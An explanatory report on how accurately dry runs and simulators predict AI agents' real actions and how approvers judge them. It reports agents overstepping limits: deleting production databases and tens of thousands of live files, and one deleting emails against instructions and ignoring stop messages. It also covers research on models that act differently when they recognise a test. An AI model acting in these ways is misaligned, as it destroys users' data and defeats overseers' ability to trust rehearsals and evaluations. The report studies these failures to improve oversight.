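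The main cause was a flaw in how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas a real robot stops. Some models had learned to cut corners by sliding, so they performed best in the situations that Habitat simulated least accurately. Kadian and colleagues then adjusted a few settings, which raised the correlation for success to 0.844 and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs to five. They chose the settings that best matched the real results, so the correlation may well be lower for another robot or building.

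Robot arms are harder to simulate than wheeled robots because small differences in friction or weight can decide whether a grip holds. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) therefore built a simulator, SIMPLER, that approximates the real setup rather than replicating it exactly. They replayed recorded movements and tuned the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed nearly the same path as the real one. They also placed photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects. In about 1,500 trials, simulated and real performance correlated strongly.

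A later comparison was less favourable to SIMPLER. *AutoEval* (2025) presents a system that tests policies automatically on a real robot arm, and compares both this system and SIMPLER with trials run by people. SIMPLER's results matched the human-run trials less closely than the automated tests did.

### A good ranking with the wrong failure rates

Li, Hsu and colleagues wanted SIMPLER to show which policy is better, rather than to reproduce each policy's real behaviour exactly. They introduced a measure for this purpose, the mean maximum rank violation. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, and let $w_{ij}$ equal 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For $N$ policies,

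$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; |R_i - R_j| \, w_{ij}.$$

For each policy, this measure takes the largest real difference in success between it and any policy the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across policies. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore raises the average only slightly, while swapping a good one with a bad one can raise it a lot. Pearson correlation lacks this property, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that the correlation can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. Newer robotics work, including *SimFoundry* (2026) and *H2RBench* (2026), reports both measures.

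A simulator can get every failure rate wrong by the same proportion and still score perfectly on both measures. If three policies really fail 10%, 20% and 40% of the time and the simulator reports 5%, 10% and 20%, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0.

Something similar happens with real data. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to imitate WebShop, a research environment in which AI agents search an online shop and buy a product that fits a request. They ran seven agents in both the imitation and WebShop itself, which counts as the real environment here.

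| Agent | Real failure rate | Simulated failure rate | Real rank | Simulated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 51% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 67% | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 83% | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 79% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 88% | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82% | 85% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 95% | 7 | 7 |

These results give a correlation of 0.97 and an MMRV of about 0.02. Only two pairs of adjacent agents swap ranks, and the real success rates within each pair differ by less than five percentage points, so the swaps may be due to chance. Someone could rely on this simulator to choose an agent for the shop, but it overstates every agent's failure rate, by 18 percentage points for GPT-5.

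Software engineers run into the same limitation. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) compares editions of a banking system on an emulation of Amazon's cloud, which doesn't reproduce the real services' delays or request limits. The paper therefore presents the comparison between editions as its result and warns against treating the absolute speeds as measurements of the real cloud.

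An approver usually has one proposed action and needs to know how likely it is to do harm, which a ranking can't show. Even an accurate average failure rate may not be enough, because the simulator could still be wrong about which actions fail.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested this by recording the actions an agent took in the simulation and replaying them in the real environment, which is very close to what happens when someone approves an action after a dry run. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, GPT-4o mini succeeded on 97% of tasks in the real game and 100% in the simulation. But when the researchers replayed the actions from the simulation in the real game, only 69% of the runs succeeded.

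### Mock services and cloud emulators

To test agents that handle email and documents without risking real accounts, researchers write mocks, which are emulators of services such as Gmail and Slack. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) describes mocks of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. Each mock stores its data in a small database, so an email that an agent deletes is gone when the agent next looks for it.

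To check the mocks against the real services, the researchers sent requests to those services from real accounts and recorded 169 request-response pairs. They compared the mocks' responses with these recordings, including the fields present, their value types and any side effects. They then wrote 328 automated tests to keep the mocks consistent with the real services, and tracked which functions they had covered.

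The comparison revealed 11 recurring types of bug. Mocks often returned a whole record where the real service returned only part of it. Some also changed their stored data differently from the real service after the same request, which is more serious for a dry run. Li, Choe and colleagues fixed all 11 types before they tested any agents, and logged 65 surprising behaviours of the real services, which are five widely used products. Mocks that nobody has checked this way probably contain many of the same errors.

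Even these mocks imitate just 189 of the 248 functions that the real services offer, and only 45 of Slack's 83. An agent can't rehearse an action that uses a missing function. The Gmail mock has 62 functions but only 33 recorded exchanges, so the researchers can't have checked every function against its own recording. The recordings date from March 2026, and the real services keep changing.

*ClawEnvKit* (2026) argues that mocks are a good enough substitute for real services when testing agents. An agent that sends a correct request to a mock of Gmail has shown the same skill as one that sends it to Gmail, because the request has the same form. According to the paper, the remaining differences are mainly changes to the real interfaces over time and the complications of logging in. This argument is reasonable for skill, but it doesn't apply to consequences, because a perfectly formed request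 can still send a salary list to the wrong person.

Cloud emulators, which let programmers try out software on their own computers before running it on a paid cloud service, have been tested more directly. In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* (2025), Mazhar, Alam and colleagues sent the same requests to two popular emulators and to the real Microsoft Azure and Amazon services, then compared the responses and the stored data. They found differences in 94 of 255 functions (37%). The emulators' makers had certified 37 of those 94 functions as fully supported.

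Some of the differences affect actions an approver would worry about. After Azure accepts a request to delete a storage container, the deletion continues in the background, and creating a container with the same name can fail until it finishes. The emulator deletes the container immediately, so the same sequence always works there. The emulators also accepted some requests that the real services refuse for lack of permission, including changes to security settings.

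Other differences don't appear in the response. If a program asks Azure to restore a deleted container, Azure brings back the container with its contents. The emulator returns the same response but creates an empty container. Mazhar and colleagues found seven cases like this, where the responses matched but the stored data differed. An approver who sees only the response would be unable to detect the difference.

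The researchers also ran the existing tests of ten software projects on both the emulators and the real services. Of nearly 900 tests that used the cloud, 100 gave different results, and 79 of these came from a single project. In 96 of the 100, the test passed on the emulator and failed on the real service, and the other four did the reverse.

That ratio probably exaggerates how one-sided emulators are. Nine of the ten projects already used emulators for routine testing, so their programmers would have noticed and dealt with most tests that failed there. When the researchers generated requests automatically instead, they classed 45 differences as sources of false alarms and 35 as sources of false reassurance. Errors in both directions are likely for a new action that nobody has adapted to the emulator.

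Many of the differences arise because emulators follow the cloud provider's formal description of its service, which is often incomplete. The description of Azure's file storage gives limits for only 63 of 107 input values. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposes having AI write emulators from the providers' documentation. This could help with permissions, because the documentation often includes, in ordinary prose, rules that the formal description omits, but the emulators would still miss undocumented behaviour.

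The real services also change. Amazon's storage service S3 handles over 200 million requests a second on average. Its interface has to keep evolving, sometimes with a complete rewrite of the software behind it, as Jaber, Jin and colleagues explain in *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services (Operational Systems)*. Amazon's engineers build reference models of S3 to check that each change still works with older programs. People outside Amazon who build an S3 emulator have to keep up with the same changes without seeing the code.

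One practical solution is to use the emulator only where it is accurate. Mazhar and colleagues wrote a tool that sends a test to the real cloud if the test uses a function known to behave differently in the emulator, and to the emulator otherwise. A dry run could likewise use a spare account on the real service for actions the emulator gets wrong, at least if they affect nobody outside that account.

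### Predicting the outcome with a language model

A language model can stand in for a service that has no emulator. Language models learn to predict the next piece of a text. When the text is a record of an agent's actions and the responses to them, predicting what comes after an action means predicting the response. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes how this lets a language model serve as a world model, a model that predicts what an action will do to the agent's surroundings.

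Suppose an agent is going to clear out a mailbox. The language model starts with a description of the mailbox, $S_0$. The agent proposes its first action, $A_1$, perhaps a search for old newsletters, and the model writes a predicted response, $S'_1$, perhaps a list of 12 messages. The agent then proposes to delete them, and the model predicts the response to that. In general,

$$S'_n = W(S_0, A_1, S'_1, \ldots, A_{n-1}, S'_{n-1}, A_n),$$

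where $W$ is the language model. Every prediction after the first depends on earlier predictions. If the real search would also have returned a message from a lawyer, the rehearsal can't show the agent deleting it, because that message was never on the predicted list.

ToolEmu was an early system of this kind. Ruan and colleagues ran it on 144 test cases, with a second language model looking for harmful behaviour by the agent. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures found this way would have been failures in the real world. For an approver, this means about three in ten alarms were false. The figure leaves out harmful actions that looked safe in the emulation, so it doesn't measure what share of harmful actions the system caught.

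Li, Wang and colleagues have since checked predictions against known correct responses. They trained small language models on tens of thousands of recorded runs from each of several environments. ALFWorld has household tasks described in text, SciWorld has simple science experiments, and StableToolBench has calls to a wide range of online tools. They compared the trained models with general models that had seen only three examples. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

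| Environment | Trained model, one step | Best general model, one step | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 77.0% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 73.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 49.1% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 66.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 48.9% | 0.0% | not measured |

The consistency ratio from the replay experiment is the success rate of plans made in the simulation and replayed in the real environment, divided by the agents' success rate when they work in the real environment from the start. The ratio for WebShop was 0.67, so plans made in the simulation succeeded about two thirds as often as plans made in WebShop itself.

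Exact matching is a harsh test, particularly for TextWorld and the online tools, where two differently worded responses can mean the same thing. The general models also date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably do better. However, forecasts from a much newer model still led Wu and colleagues' AI approver to refuse most of the harmless commands in their test. The difference between environments is still large. A small trained model predicts a household game almost perfectly but matches an online tool's response about half the time.

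Imperfect predictions can still improve decisions. In WebShop, a purchase is final and ends the task. Li, Wang and colleagues had each agent predict the outcome of a purchase and buy only if it predicted success. With at most two such checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, while GPT-5's rose only from 51.0% to 53.3%. Allowing more checks didn't reliably help, and GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 25.6% with up to 50. The experiment measured successful purchases, so it doesn't show how many good purchases the checks delayed or prevented.

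For agents that operate websites, some systems predict only the changes to a page's accessibility tree, which is a text outline of its buttons, links and fields. This leaves less room for error than predicting the whole page. However, a click can also charge a card or notify a colleague, and these effects may not appear in the outline.

### What fidelity depends on

Simulations are most accurate in closed environments, where fixed rules and a known starting point determine what happens. He and Lim describe simulation as feasible for games and running code but difficult in open-ended settings. ALFWorld is a closed environment, and the researchers also gave their model a full description of the starting state, which could include the contents of shut drawers. A model that predicts an action's effects for an approver will rarely have as much information about a company's mailboxes.

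WebShop is more open because search results depend on a large catalogue that the model can't fully remember. When Li, Wang and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. An agent could often start its dry run with real data too, before asking for approval. It could count the rows in a table or list the members of a mailing list instead of guessing, which normally changes nothing.

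The length of the action matters because errors accumulate. If each step has a chance $e$ of introducing an error that affects the outcome, and the errors are independent, the chance that a prediction of $n$ steps is still right is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, about 90% of ten-step predictions and 61% of fifty-step predictions are right. With an error rate of 20%, only 11% of ten-step predictions are right. When the error rate per step is small, the chance of at least one error grows almost in proportion to the number of steps at first, then more slowly as it nears 100%.

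Real predictions don't follow this formula exactly. At 70.6% accuracy per step, only about 3% of ten-step runs in TextWorld would match the game word for word, but the consistency ratio there was 0.92 because many of the mismatches didn't matter to the plan. Errors can also accumulate faster than the formula suggests, since one wrong prediction may lead to a situation unlike anything in the training data. It is therefore more reliable to rehearse and run a long action in parts, checking the real system after each one, but this only works if the agent can safely stop partway.

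The most important factor for an approver is whether the simulation includes the harmful effect at all. *MOCKMASTER* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) explains that programmers who write mocks by hand tend to cover only common, successful responses. Its example is a beach-equipment shop whose software checks the weather forecast for storms and high winds before accepting a booking, but doesn't check for dangerous surf on a calm, sunny day. A mock that returns only ordinary forecasts would never reveal the mistake.

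The MockMaster system splits a response into its parts, uses a language model to generate varied values for each part, and recombines them into many possible responses, including timeouts and server errors. In tests on ten services, it exposed 119 distinct server errors. On one service, the number of distinct failures found rose from 7 to 22. But MockMaster works from the service's formal description, so it can't vary an effect that the description omits.

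Language models have a similar weakness with unusual actions. Li, Wang and colleagues trained their models on recordings from GPT-4o, and the simulations were often least reliable for weaker agents, which did things GPT-4o seldom did. In one SciWorld experiment, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o mini rose from 0.49 to 0.81 when the researchers instead trained on the same amount of data from four different agents. A predictor has usually seen the fewest examples of strange actions, which are the ones where an approver most needs a good prediction.

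As with CrowdStrike's tests, repeating a rehearsal doesn't help if the rehearsal leaves out the harmful effect. Suppose a mock mailbox stores each message under the address it was sent to but doesn't imitate mailing lists. If an agent sends a salary file to an all-staff address, every rehearsal will show one message to one recipient, and the approver won't see that the real message would reach four thousand people.

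## Why might an AI agent act differently in earnest than in rehearsal?

The real action may differ from the rehearsal even if the rehearsal ran on a perfect copy of the real system. Many agents choose their commands again after the approver says yes, and they may choose different ones.

### Chance

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely one. Most providers set the temperature to 1.0 by default, according to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026). Setting it to zero should remove the randomness, but *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that repeated calls can still produce different results. In an agent, a small difference early on can change everything after it, such as when a slightly different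 search misses the backup script.

*Agentic Security* (2026), which examines AI tools that look for security holes, describes two customers who repeated a scan on unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. It also gives a limit on how often two runs can match. If a run involves $L$ random decisions, each with at most a $\kappa$ chance of coming out the same way twice, the chance that two runs agree on every decision is at most $\kappa^L$. With $\kappa = 0.99$ and 100 decisions, that limit is about 37%.

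Two runs can take different paths and still end in the same place, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency of outcome separately from consistency of path. An approver cares mostly about the outcome. The usual measure of it is pass^k, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines as the probability that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ runs of the same task. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

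$$\text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would complete ten runs in a row only 35% of the time.

*CoworkerBench* (2026) reports results on everyday office tasks. The best agent, a version of OpenAI's Astra 6.2, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. If every task had the same 68.2% chance of success, those figures would be about 97% and 32%. So the agent's chance of success varies a great deal between tasks. It solved some every time, failed others every time, and had mixed results on the remaining 34%.

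These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a successful rehearsal would be followed by a failure. If the agent solved a task on one or two of its three runs, and two of the three are picked at random, the chance that the first succeeded and the second failed is one third. Such tasks are 34% of the total, so this happens in about 11% of all pairs. The first run succeeds in about 68% of pairs, so about one success in six would be followed by a failure.

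Many of those failures would be harmless, such as an unfinished report. But in half of the 32 tasks with mixed results, the agent did something the task prohibited in at least one of the failed runs. In one task, the agent did well in some runs but in others made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. Roughly 4% to 8% of successful runs would be followed by a run in which the agent did something forbidden, depending on how many of the failed runs broke a rule.

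In other benchmarks, too, the variation is concentrated in certain tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the score on a typical task hardly changed between repeats, but of the 24 tasks that an agent passed at least once, it failed half on another run. Depending on the model, results varied on 18% to 46% of tasks. Even that measurement was unstable, since a second set of runs with the 46% model, on a larger set of tasks, gave 25%. *ContractBench* (2026) set the temperature to zero and replaced the real clock with a simulated one. Repeated runs then gave identical results for 86.6% of model-task combinations, and most of the remaining variation came from tasks where timing mattered.

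### How much repeated rehearsals can prove

An approver could ask for more than one rehearsal. Suppose the agent fails with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After one clean run, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 95%, because an agent that fails 19 times in 20 still has a 5% chance of passing one trial. The bound falls to 26% after ten clean runs and to about 5% after sixty. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 clean runs.

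The bound is pessimistic because it uses only the $n$ runs. An approver who knows that, for similar agents, about one success in six is followed by a failure has no reason to fear a 95% failure rate after one clean run. But the bound is too optimistic if rehearsals can miss the harm. If they detect it 60% of the time, and the misses are random rather than always for the same harms, the bound after sixty clean runs rises from about 5% to about 8%. The runs may also share a cause of failure or success. For example, sixty rehearsals from the same database snapshot test that snapshot's data only once.

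A much easier way to deal with chance is to stop the agent from choosing again. The harness can record the exact commands from the rehearsal and run them after approval. A saved SQL script works this way, whereas approving a written plan usually leaves the agent to work out the commands later. With recorded commands, the approver no longer has to consider how often the agent would choose differently, so one accurate rehearsal can be more useful than sixty runs of an agent that replans.

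The disadvantage is that a recording can't adapt. If the recorded command deletes the hundred oldest messages in a folder, and someone moves an old contract into that folder before the approver answers, the command deletes the contract. An agent working live might have noticed it.

### Changes between approval and execution

Crypto wallets, the programs that hold the keys to a person's digital money, have a widely used form of dry run. Before the user signs a transaction, the wallet simulates it against a recent copy of the blockchain's records and shows the expected result, such as one token going out and another coming in. But the signature generally authorises the transaction, not the result shown. Other people's transactions may run first and change the data it depends on. Usually this changes the price slightly. A dishonest counterparty can also arrange for conditions to change after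 the simulation, so that a transaction that looked profitable takes the user's money.

Databases have the same gap, and it grows with the time an approver takes. If relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of at least one during a wait of $t$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If conditions that affect the agent's actions change once an hour on average, there is an 8% chance of a change during a five-minute wait for approval. If the request waits for a working day, a change is almost certain. Careful reading adds to the delay, so a diligent approver is more likely than a hasty one to approve an outdated rehearsal.

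Some tools check for changes between the rehearsal and the real run. The current version of Prisma's database management software stores a marker in each database that identifies the version of its structure. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that a migration won't run if the database isn't at the version it was planned for. The marker covers tables, fields and indexes, so it probably wouldn't stop a migration that deletes inactive accounts if their number had jumped from 12 to 4,000 since the rehearsal.

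### Agents that mistook live data for test data

In three cases from 2026, an agent destroyed live data while working on what it treated as a test system. These cases suggest that rehearsals need their own safeguards.

The first case comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April, Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database, and one request wiped it in nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would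 affect only staging. That may not be the real cause, because a model's explanation of its own action can be wrong.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about the request and the overly powerful token. But Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit tokens, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but were easy to overlook. Their accounts also differed at first over the damage. Crane believed the newest usable backup was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data, which Crane confirmed on 27 April in a post that Tom's Hardware quotes.

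Neither account mentions a rehearsal, and the agent asked nobody for approval. Deleting a copy of the volume in a sandbox might not have helped, because the copy would have disappeared as intended. An approver would have needed to know which live service depended on the original. Railway already showed users a list of pending changes before they took effect and gave them 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website. The agent's request went through a different route that had neither protection. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to that route.

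In the July case, the rehearsal tool itself caused the damage. To plan a migration, older versions of Prisma use a shadow database, a disposable second database that Prisma empties at the start of each run and in which it replays earlier migrations. Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes the shadow database's main purpose as detecting problems, including possible data loss. On 28 July, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, an agent running Claude Opus 5 gave Prisma the address of a live database as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

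The developer's own post, quoted in the AI Incident Database, confirms that the agent wiped the whole database within ten minutes. Madden, who writes for Prisma, describes the same mechanism and mentions the case. A Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, adds that the developer had let the agent run commands on the live database of a personal website without asking for approval. According to the report, Prisma then began to rebuild the tables from an outdated folder of migrations, so two tables missing from that folder vanished. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

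The comparison the agent requested couldn't have served as a warning, because Prisma empties the database before it produces a result. To catch the mistake, an approver would have had to notice that the address in the command belonged to production. People make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's forum, a user describes typing the same command with a production address. Prisma's current version avoids the danger by planning migrations without connecting to any database.

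In the September case, a developer was repairing software that analyses old stock-option prices. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer told Claude Code to make its changes in copies and leave the original files alone. The first ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live files.

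The agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror, but the script followed the junctions and deleted what it found there. SecurityLab's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) cites the script's log, which recorded 55,550 deleted files, 7,332 from the mirror and 48,218 from the live project. The deletion took 103 seconds. The script also damaged the project's stored history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, all of these figures come from the developer, whose Reddit post has since disappeared. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

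None of the reports describes a rehearsal of the cleanup script. A preview that counted the files would probably have exposed the problem, since 55,550 files is more than seven times the number in the mirror. A list of file paths might not have, because a path that runs through a junction appears to lie inside the mirror. A trial in a second copy would have deleted the live files if the copying program kept the junctions, and would have made the script look safe when it wasn't if the program replaced them with ordinary folders. YoloFS, the file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer, might have caught the deletions, but only if it covered the live folder as well as the mirror.

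In another case, Claude wiped a developer's 700-gigabyte home directory during a test of deletion safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Users who let agents set up and run tests without approval rely on the agents to distinguish the test system from everything outside it.

### A larger job

An agent can also fail in a real run because the job is bigger, even if each step is the same. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had an agent called OpenClaw sort a small test inbox for weeks. In February 2026, she pointed it at her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

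Yue's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), is that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's record of its work approaches that limit, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. Here, the summary apparently left out the instruction to wait. Yue sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it.

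This differs from the scale problems in staging, where a larger load overwhelms the software that an agent or engineer has changed. In Yue's case, the mail system worked normally, but the agent had lost its instructions. Weeks of clean runs couldn't have revealed this, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. The bound for repeated runs doesn't apply here, because it holds only if the rehearsals and the real run have the same chance of failure.

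The weeks of success affected Yue's judgement. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she calls the episode a "rookie mistake" and says she had become overconfident. The cause may not be fully settled. Before the incident, she had removed every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as still unsure whether she had missed one.

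A rehearsal for a job like this should be long enough to trigger compaction at least once. Enforcing the rule in the harness is safer still. If the harness blocks every deletion until the user approves it, the rule holds even if a summary leaves it out.

### Noticing a test

Finally, an agent may behave differently because it recognises that it is in a rehearsal. Signs of a test can include made-up names, an oddly empty mailbox or a database called "staging". *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well models recognise tests, points out that this could bias results in either direction. A model might behave well because it detects an evaluation, or badly because it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

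Measured rates of models suspecting a test vary widely. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots and includes hazardous requests. Where the model's reasoning was visible, it suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of cases with a single response and 6% of cases where the model kept acting and seeing the results. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) found no clear sign of suspicion in 3,120 records of agents booking trips, but that check used one small model as the judge and counted only explicit evidence.

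All these rates may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that asking the model directly doesn't reveal whether it had recognised the test during the original task.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *SayDo*, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Two other models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But this doesn't prove that suspicion caused the caution, since an obviously dangerous request could prompt both. In one case, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct answer, then poured the liquid anyway. *SayDo* finds no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes.

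Experiments that intervene on a model give stronger evidence that recognising a test can change how it behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting the model's internal activity during a test made it behave as it did with real users. But the same review cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test have little effect on what they do. How often the effect occurs in ordinary use is unknown.

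Most of this research concerns safety evaluations, where the tester hides the test. A dry run for an approver often isn't hidden, and the agent may even have created the test copy itself. If the agent is more careful in the copy than in production, the approver sees too little of the risk. The agent could also be less careful in the copy, as the PocketOS agent was if its explanation is right. The approver would then see risky actions that the agent wouldn't take in production. Running the commands recorded in the dry run prevents the agent from changing its behaviour after approval, although a script it has written could still check where it is running.

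## Does a ready-made, tested plan push people towards approving it?

Even when a dry run shows exactly what the agent will do, the approver can still make a bad decision. In the Neon example, the user receives a finished, tested migration and only has to say yes. Psychologists have studied four effects that could lead someone in that position to approve more than the evidence justifies.

| Effect | What could trigger it in a dry run | Predicted change in the approver |
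|---|---|---|
| Default effect | Approving is the prepared, easy option | Approves more plans, harmful and harmless |
| Anchoring | The report contains a number, such as an estimated risk | Moves their own estimate towards that number |
| Framing | The report counts successes rather than failures | Approves more plans, harmful and harmless |
| Automation bias | A machine has already given a verdict | Checks less, and misses what the machine missed |

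Defaults and framing would mainly raise the approver's cut-off $c$ and leave $d'$ unchanged, while automation bias would lower the remaining scrutiny $r$. Anchoring could work in either direction. For example, an approver might be too relaxed about a migration if the agent puts its risk at 1%, or too nervous if the agent puts it at 60%.

### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Some countries register people as organ donors only if they tick a box, while others register everyone who doesn't opt out. Donor rates are far higher in the opt-out countries.

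*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways defaults affect choices. The first is ease, since keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. Typing "yeah do it" is quicker than working out what is wrong with a migration and explaining it to the agent. The second is implied endorsement, since people often take the default as advice from whoever set it. The third is that people compare the alternatives with the default as if they already had it, and they tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. After a dry run the new column already exists on the test branch, so refusing it may feel like giving something up.

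Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 data sets covering 73,675 people to measure the effect of making an option the default. The average effect was a Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two groups in standard deviations) of 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people choosing it by 27 percentage points on average. The results varied widely. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 46 data sets and not significant in ten. In the other two, people chose the option less often when it was the default.

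To find out why, two coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger the three mechanisms. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw more endorsement or a stronger reference point, but ease made no detectable difference, perhaps because few of the experiments made opting out hard. Real institutions sometimes make it hard, as Chile did when it stopped letting people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card and began to require a notarised statement.

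The 0.68 figure doesn't transfer directly to approval prompts, because Jachimowicz and colleagues included only comparisons between opting in and opting out. They excluded comparisons with a forced choice, in which people must pick an option. Most approval prompts are forced choices, because the agent waits until the user answers. Strictly speaking, their default is refusal. Approval would be a true default if the agent went ahead unless someone stopped it within a minute, and the 0.68 is more relevant to that case. In an ordinary prompt, a prepared plan still has the advantages of ease and endorsement, but these studies don't measure the effect of those advantages without a default.

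White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, ran four experiments and pooled them with four pilot experiments. Defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial effect or none when they had longer. An approver who answers a prompt in two seconds is probably more influenced by a ready-made plan than one who spends ten minutes reading the SQL.

### How much of the nudge research survives correction

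Defaults are a kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that doesn't remove any options. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average $d$ of 0.43. They also found moderate publication bias, which means that studies with positive results are more likely to be published, making the average of published studies too high.

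*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with statistical models that estimate how many unfavourable results are missing. The average effect fell to 0.04. Despite the title, this doesn't show that nudges fail, because the data fitted about equally well with a small average effect and with none. The evidence against an effect was strong only for some types of nudge, such as those that provide information. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the corrected average was 0.12, with a plausible range of zero to 0.43. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, that average rose to 0.23, and the data favoured an effect by about three to one.

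Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got average effects between -0.01 and 0.08. But they name defaults as one of the few exceptions to the claim in their title. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) reports an average effect of 0.58 for defaults, though this is based on 14 observations and has a confidence interval of 0.17 to 1.00.

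Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published effects are positive, and that the models behind the corrected averages assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. When only the positive half of the curve is visible, the models treat the negative half as unpublished. But the true effects might be lopsided, with many nudges doing almost nothing and a few doing a lot. The published data don't show which explanation is right.

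Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects in these models still average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. The positive half of any curve centred on zero has a positive average, so these averages reflect how widely the effects vary, not whether nudges usually work. A more informative estimate is that about 72% of the significant positive results would probably be significant again if someone repeated the studies exactly.

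The average effect across all nudges has little relevance to an approver anyway, since it combines studies of cafeteria portions with studies of pension forms. Defaults have better support than most nudges, but only a test of a particular approval screen could establish how far it pushes its users.

### Anchors and decisions

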